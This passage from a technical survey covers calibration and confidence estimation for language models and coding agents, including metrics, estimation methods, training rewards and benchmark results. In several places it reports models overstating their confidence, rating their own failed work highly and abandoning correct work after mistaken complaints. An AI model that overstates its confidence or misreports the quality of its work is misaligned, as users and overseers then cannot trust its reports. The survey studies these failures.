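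Small samples cause the opposite problem. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance moves each bin's accuracy away from its true rate. If claims at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, the gap between confidence and measured accuracy will average about 0.10 in samples of ten and about 0.01 in samples of a thousand. A developer with twenty forecasts can't tell an ECE of 0.05 from zero. More elaborate estimators can help, but according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from limited data without assumptions about the model.

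Language models use few distinct numbers when they state their confidence, which makes their answers easier to group. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. A researcher could therefore group answers by exact confidence value, although the rarer values would still have small samples.

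The confidence scores the models gave most often were too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a score of 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 across the six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 now have successors, which may use the scale differently.

Dai and Wang also report AUROC values from 0.74 to 0.88, but the value for Gemini, 0.79, is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini was right on 78% of all its answers, so those with a confidence of 100 were hardly more accurate than the rest. With so many tied scores and so small a difference in accuracy, AUROC for the pooled answers could not exceed about 0.57. Averaging over three sets of questions may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

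AUROC has limits even when it is calculated correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that output length can distort it. If longer outputs tend to contain more errors, a score that only tracks length will appear to detect errors. This is a concern for agents, whose runs vary widely in length. Good calibration at each step of a run also does not guarantee good calibration for the final result.

### What "likely" means

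Agents often write "likely" or "possible" instead of a number. These words have no fixed meaning unless a standard defines them, and standards differ. A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's guidance, where "likely" starts at 66%. Meanings vary much more without a standard. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

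Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood and compared the answers with the combined results of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but their numbers were mostly higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

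Their results also show that phrases that seem equivalent can convey different probabilities. The average probabilities people gave for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%, so "unlikely to fail" implies a chance of success 15 percentage points higher than "likely to work". For the models, the difference is about 4 points.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had two models answer questions using expressions of uncertainty, then converted the expressions to numbers with a table of people's average interpretations of 115 such expressions. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the converted scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, AUROC was below 0.5, so wording that people would read as more confident tended to accompany wrong answers.

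The probability a model assigns to a word can also differ from how often the model is right when it uses that word. A model might define "likely" as 75% but be right 95% of the time when it uses the word in a report. Converting an agent's hedges into probabilities therefore requires a record of how often that agent's claims with each hedge were correct.

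## Methods for producing calibrated confidence

A coding agent may write "the cause is a time-zone error" without saying how likely that is. A developer can get a numerical confidence estimate for a single claim in several ways.

| Method | Access it needs | Cost beyond the answer | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none | One meaning is split among several wordings |
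| Asking for a number | Text only | A few tokens | The number is too high |
| Sampling and agreement | Text only, and usually a small model to compare answers | Five to ten more answers | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Classifier on internal values | The model's internals and labelled answers | Training once, then almost none | It fails on new subjects |
| Second model as judge | The claim and any source | One more call | The judge is overconfident too |

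### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The simplest confidence score, which *CalibraRL* (2026) uses, is the average of these probabilities. If the agent writes its diagnosis in three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.99, the score is 0.88. But only the first token involved a choice between diagnoses. The other two completed the phrase and raised the average.

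A second problem is that a model can split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Suppose it assigns 50% to "UTC" and 45% to "Coordinated Universal Time". Each answer looks doubtful on its own, although the model assigns 95% to their shared meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes this point and adds that scores built from a sequence's likelihood depend on its length.

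Models that reason before answering add a third problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the token probabilities of final answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing the final one, so the last tokens looked nearly certain. The scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

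In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried a more direct version, now called P(True). They asked a model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". This avoids the wording problem but still requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

### Asking for a number

Any model can state its confidence in words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with token-probability confidence in 15 of 16 settings on one open model. However, stated confidence is often too high.

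*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives averages over three sets of open-ended questions.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then state one confidence | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| List several answers with probabilities that add up to 1 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
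| State one confidence, averaged over five samples | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| List several answers, averaged over five samples | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The model lists alternative answers, including "none of the above". This probably helps because the model has to assign less probability to its top answer. For an agent, this takes only a small change to one prompt.

Averaging across samples can worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. On questions about a supplied passage, it raised GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.01 to 0.11, probably because a few stray samples lowered the model's confidence in correct answers.

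A model may also report its confidence in the wrong thing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer. They did so in 6.9% to 79.6% of such cases. Some instead reported values such as 0.95, apparently expressing confidence in the decision not to answer.

It also matters when an agent is asked for its confidence. Bui (2026) found in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* that a bare complaint lowers agents' confidence about as much when their work is correct as when it is faulty. Bui had Gemini agents list their main claims, the check behind each one and their confidence before they read the user's reply. In one code-review test, Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned correct work in response to mistaken complaints 8.9% of the time without the list and never with it. Writing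 the same list after reading the complaint helped very little.

The list also helped when no user was involved. Agents re-checked their least certain claim before submitting, which improved accuracy and confidence estimates for all five models. Bui still describes the numbers as the models' own estimates, not calibrated probabilities.

### Sampling and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation by meaning instead of wording, clustering two answers together if each entails the other. For example, "The cause is a time-zone error in the expiry check" entails "the cause is a time-zone error", but not the reverse, so a strict comparison would put them in separate clusters.

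Suppose a developer asks for ten diagnoses of the login bug. Seven blame time zones, two blame a short session limit and one blames a faulty cookie. With p_k as the share of answers in cluster k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

The entropy would range from 0 if all ten answers matched to 2.30 if all ten differed. If the three minority answers all differed, the entropy would be 0.94, although the leading diagnosis would still have seven votes.

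Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so all three diagnoses would get the same 0.80. To score the leading diagnosis alone, the developer could use its 70% share. Neither number is necessarily a calibrated probability.

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation for how well it performs. Using ten samples requires generating ten answers and running up to 90 entailment checks to compare every pair in both directions. With five samples, Wang and Zhang measured an average AUROC of 0.76 for semantic entropy, slightly below the 0.77 from asking once for a list of alternatives. A related method called Deg, which uses the strength of agreement between every pair of answers instead of forming strict clusters, reached 0.78.

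In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) also found that Deg and a similar method, EigV, performed best overall among 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and code. The results depended on the type of task, so a method that works on trivia may not suit bug reports.

Checking whether samples agree also fails to catch errors when the model has learned something false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently. If all ten samples give time zones as the cause of a login bug because that is a common cause, the entropy is 0 whatever the real cause is.

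### Classifiers on internal values

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal values a model has computed by the end of its answer. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. Researchers set the weights using answers they have already marked right or wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. On new HotpotQA questions, the probe's ECE was 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, barely better than guessing. On six other sets of questions, its ECE rose to 0.38. They also trained a second model of the same size only to score answers. It did better on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but on the other sets these worsened to 0.24 and 0.58.

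These results come from one probe on one small model. Damani and colleagues cite earlier work that found detailed information about errors in models' internal values, so a probe on other layers might do better. The drop on new subjects is more worrying for agents, because their tasks change from day to day.

### Judges and products that sell scores

A second model can judge a claim, as in citation checks, and give a probability with its verdict. General-purpose models can do this. Several companies now also sell "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. The makers present these models' probabilities as a measure of certainty.

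*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these products with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 labelled responses. One task was to spot responses that conflicted with a supplied source or lacked support in it. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound responses) of about 83%. Judging the task's 2,675 responses cost $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.09 with Decider.

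Decider missed more of the faulty responses than GPT-6 Sol (31.5% against 5.9%) but wrongly flagged fewer of the sound ones (3.2% against 28.8%). GPT-6 Sol was clearly better at judging whether a response followed its instructions, scoring 78.9% against Decider's 71.1%.

Liu and colleagues found the decision models overconfident, though less so than the GPT-6 models. The decision models' confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. Sending the best decision model's least confident verdicts to another decision model still raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five types of error. The team used the same data to choose the number of verdicts to send, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller.

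Other products combine several signals into one "trust score". Cleanlab, a company that has sold such scores, helped develop BSDetector, a published method. It adds 0.7 times the agreement among sampled answers to 0.3 times the model's own verdict, which counts as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". For the leading diagnosis of the login bug, an agreement score of 0.7 and a verdict of "not sure" would give a trust score of 0.64.

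In Wang and Zhang's independent test, BSDetector had an average AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.17. Averaging five stated confidences did better on both measures. They tested the published method, and a commercial service built on it could perform differently.

Buyers can easily mistake any score between 0 and 1 for a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes a suite of scorers that rescales its outputs to this range where necessary. Rescaling makes scores easier to compare but doesn't calibrate them.

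### Temperature and Platt scaling

A developer who has enough answers marked right or wrong can correct a score's level. Let z be the log-odds of the raw confidence c, which is ln(c / (1 − c)), and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. The two standard corrections are:

- **Temperature scaling:** p = σ(z / T)
- **Platt scaling:** p = σ(az + b)

The developer chooses T, or a and b, to fit the marked answers, then tests the result on other marked answers. A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. With T = 2, for example, 95% becomes 81%.

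The badly overconfident agent in the table of scoring examples gave 99% to ten claims, nine of them right, and 95% to another ten, only three of them right. Platt scaling with a ≈ 1.84 and b ≈ −6.28 changes these scores to 90% and 30%. ECE falls from 0.37 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.365 to 0.15. Temperature scaling couldn't lower the 95% scores to 30%, because no positive temperature moves a score from above 50% to below it.

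AUROC stays at 0.81 because scaling keeps the claims in the same order when *a* is positive. If an agent was right six times out of ten at both 90% and 60% confidence, the best Platt correction gives every claim 60%, which corrects the level but can't improve the ranking. Scaling would therefore suit the token-probability scores in the HotpotQA test, which ranked claims well but had a poor level. It could do little for the probe, whose level was good but whose ranking was poor.

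A correction may not carry over to new questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) fitted a correction for P(True) on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, accepting answers only when the corrected score exceeded 75%. This method scored worse than telling the models they could reply "I abstain".

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a probability. It works like this:

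1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. For each question, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these values. For n questions and a permitted error rate α, take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 questions and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. With the shares from the ten samples as probabilities, the set for the login bug would contain the time-zone error (70%) and the short session limit (20%), but not the faulty cookie (10%).

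Sets made this way are guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities only make the sets larger.

The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning the new case could just as well have been any of the old ones. A new model version or an unfamiliar codebase can break this assumption. An agent's own behaviour can also break it, since each step changes what the agent sees next. Lin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, uncertainty methods built on independent, similar cases generally don't fit agents.

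The 90% is also an average over cases. If five in six bugs are easy, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of easy bugs but only 50% of hard ones, the overall figure is still 90%.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Scaling and conformal prediction work on a finished model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by OpenAI researchers, traced part of the problem to how developers test and train models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which tests coding agents.

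Grading is only part of their explanation. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong tests discourage this.

They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability p, its average score is

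p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

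Penalizing wrong answers can change how models rank. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) re-scored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38.2% of answers right and 60.8% wrong. When each wrong answer lost a point, it dropped to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. All eight models had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have ranked first with a score of zero.

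Models don't always follow the threshold they are given. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. Yet with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

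Larger models seem to do better, but still poorly. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. A developer is therefore probably better off asking the model for a confidence number and having ordinary software apply the threshold.

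### Training with a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead of the test. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The score is the usual one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01.

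The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the full reward, an answer that is right with probability p and stated with confidence p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper score, but it would not work here because an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

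The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of them. They tested it on more HotpotQA questions and six other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained with right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

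The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, the same results it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, although the model was already badly overconfident before this training.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the team told the RLCR model to skip its discussion of uncertainty, ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding such a discussion to the other trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

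An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still too high to act on the model's confidence scores directly. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. All these results come from one small model, so they don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

### How recent models score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guesses with an honest 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five models did worse than the random baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, at 0.367.

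A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite being right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had stated their overall success rate as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did, and Gemini's score depended more on its accuracy.

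Two other tests compare average confidence with accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models read values off charts and reason with them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match anonymous writing to authors of different ages.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 89% |
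| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 98% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 98% |
| Matching writing to authors | GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 63% | 64% |

OpenAI's models improved greatly on the matching task in two years. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes declined to answer, which GPT-4o never did. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, never declined and remained among the most confident. Matching averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Sánchez reports that on harder questions about a folder of financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

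Language models still do poorly on questions where none of the options is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 legal questions and let it decline to answer. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but finding that cut-off required questions with known answers.

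## Confidence in the outcome of a long agent run

The methods described so far score a single answer. A developer who gives an agent the login bug wants to know whether the whole run, which may take dozens of steps, will end in a working fix.

If each of an agent's 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of succeeding, the chance that they all succeed is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. But agents can correct their own mistakes. If this agent corrects 80% of them, only 0.4% of its steps do lasting damage, and the chance of a good result rises to 0.996²⁰, or 92%. The same 98% success rate per step can therefore mean a 33% or an 8% chance of failure, depending on how many mistakes the agent corrects.

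Current models still usually fail to complete long chains of work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from version 5.1 to 5.5 one release at a time. The agent started each request from the code it had left after the previous one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, satisfied every request in a chain in 18.5% of its runs. An agent with an independent 81% chance of satisfying each request would complete a chain of eight about as often. For 38 of the tasks, no model completed the chain in any run.

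### Why step scores don't multiply

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for runs. At step t, let c_t be the agent's confidence that the step will achieve its own aim, and let Y_t be 1 if it does. Let R_t be the agent's estimate of the chance that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, and let Y be 1 if the run succeeds.

- **Step-level calibration:** Pr(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p for every p the agent states.
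- **Trajectory-level calibration:** Pr(Y = 1 | R_t = r) = r for every r the agent states, at each step t separately.

An agent can meet the step-level definition perfectly while the product of its step scores is badly wrong. Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is right for each step, and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the coin instead makes one step succeed on heads and the other on tails, the step scores are still right and the run always fails. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

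p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplying an agent's step scores gives the probability that the whole run succeeds if each score is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The scores may not be probabilities of this kind, because the agent can miss an earlier mistake.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in 512 runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the agent's distance from its goal, which a planner built into the game can calculate. The product of the success rates for the first 20 steps was 49.0%, but the actual rate of getting all 20 right was 62.2%. The actual rate was higher because mistakes tend to fall in the same runs, which leaves more runs without any.

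An agent's own step scores can err in the opposite direction, by being too high. If it claims 99% confidence in each of 20 independent steps but gets only 95% of them right, multiplying its scores gives an 82% chance that the whole run succeeds, when the true chance is 36%. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 for the model's stated confidence in single answers and 0.36–0.53 when those confidences were multiplied to score whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in single answers contributed about ten times as much to the overestimate as the correlation did.

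The arithmetic about repaired slips also assumes that repairs take no extra steps. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B got back to where it had been in about 60% of the runs that contained a backward step, but only 10% of those runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the 50-step limit, because the agent had used up its steps undoing its mistakes. Harder games probably also produced more backward steps, so the mistakes may not have caused all of these failures. At the first backward step, the model's average confidence in its action was 86%.

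A run can fail even when every step is correct. The ALFWorld figures imply that about a fifth of the runs with no backward step failed, because a step that achieves nothing still counts as correct. Similarly, a coding agent could open 50 relevant files without error and never fix the bug.

### Forecasts made during the run

An agent can avoid multiplication by directly estimating the run's chance of success at each step. Lin and colleagues collected such estimates from four combinations of model and task. The last two columns of the table show the average estimate minus the success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

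| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA questions | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA questions | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were much too confident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. A single score for the whole run can hide this overconfidence. For example, Qwen2.5-32B had a modest overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125.

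This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early. On HotpotQA, 77% of Qwen2.5-32B's three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent that gave the same estimate throughout would therefore look increasingly overconfident as the easy runs dropped out, so it should lower its estimate the longer a run continues, even without other signs of failure.

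Software can use this fact without querying the model. In ALFWorld, a formula based only on the number of steps taken ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama. The models' own estimates scored 0.53 and 0.29, so Llama's were worse than guessing. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, Lin and colleagues found that the step count was almost useless for ranking Gemini's runs, and Gemini's own estimates ranked them better. A developer who tests a confidence score on long runs should compare it with a step counter before adopting it.

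The same agent can also be overconfident about the whole run and underconfident about individual steps, so accurate estimates of one kind are not evidence that the other kind is accurate. Late in its ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of finishing the task by 42 points and underestimated by 31 points the chance that its current step was correct.

### One hundred patches, before, during and after

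*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on coding agents. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. This agent could read and search the code but not change it or run tests.

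The estimating agent made its estimates under four conditions. Before the run, it had the task description and the original code. During the run, it judged the unfinished work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's length. The other two conditions came after the run, when it reviewed the patch. In one it was simply asked to judge whether the patch was correct, and in the other it was told to look for bugs first.

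| Model (true success rate) | Condition | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
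| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high in every row. Using each model's success rate as the estimate for every patch would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than the agents' best scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT's confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, but Gemini's confidence was 72% in its own patches and 91% in GPT's.

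#### Before the work

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

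The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The safer reading is that seeing the finished patch did not detectably help. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. If there were no real difference, all three models would still have a lower AUROC after the work about one time in eight.

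#### During the work

Confidence fell as the work went on. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's average estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%. Claude's final estimate was below its true success rate.

These doubts were a poor guide to which runs would fail. Average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded, by 46 points against 38. A team that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

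Claude's low estimates also show that agents are not always overconfident late in a run. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the agent doing the task gave the estimates, while here a separate agent examined a run it knew was unfinished. An observer may be quicker to treat incomplete work as a bad sign, but the tasks and models also differed.

#### Looking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered ECE for all three models. In one example, a patch that failed was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw that the patch added the identifier to a list of fields and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another function would drop the identifier before it reached the user, and gave the patch 25%. The instruction raised the cost of review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

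When most patches fail and the estimates are too high, anything that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, so a lower ECE does not prove that the reviewers found real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the instruction lowered the estimates for good patches and for bad ones.

| Model | Average drop for good patches | Average drop for bad patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
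| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the instruction only lowered the reviewer's estimates. Platt scaling lowered the ordinary reviewer's estimates much more accurately, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30, though it left their ranking unchanged. The 0.01 probably understates the error on new tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks, so Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and tested the formula on the same set.

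For Gemini and Claude, the larger drop for bad patches suggests the reviewers found some real faults. But there were so few successful patches that chance could still explain the difference (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

The instruction to look for bugs also made the models agree less often, which matters to anyone who asks several models for a second opinion. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

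### Newer models

All three models now have successors. Tests of newer models cover only parts of the experiment.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, then ran each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. For one task about a web connection, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88% success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

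Gaps like these shrink automatically as models improve. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time on the easier tasks, so it could not have overestimated by more than 27 points. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time, so it could have overestimated by as much as 78 points.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and rate their own work from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with scores from hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, and several times gave itself a rating in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points.

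Opus 5's modest self-ratings may be partly a ceiling effect, because its work scored about 97% in these studies, which left little room to overestimate. Both newer models did very badly on one program, the PHP interpreter, but rated their work at around 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. These ratings estimate how much of the work is correct, not the probability of success, and the study was preliminary.

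Newer models therefore seem less overconfident on average, mostly because they fail less often. The PHP example suggests that their confidence can still be far too high on the tasks they fail, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

### Using features of the whole run

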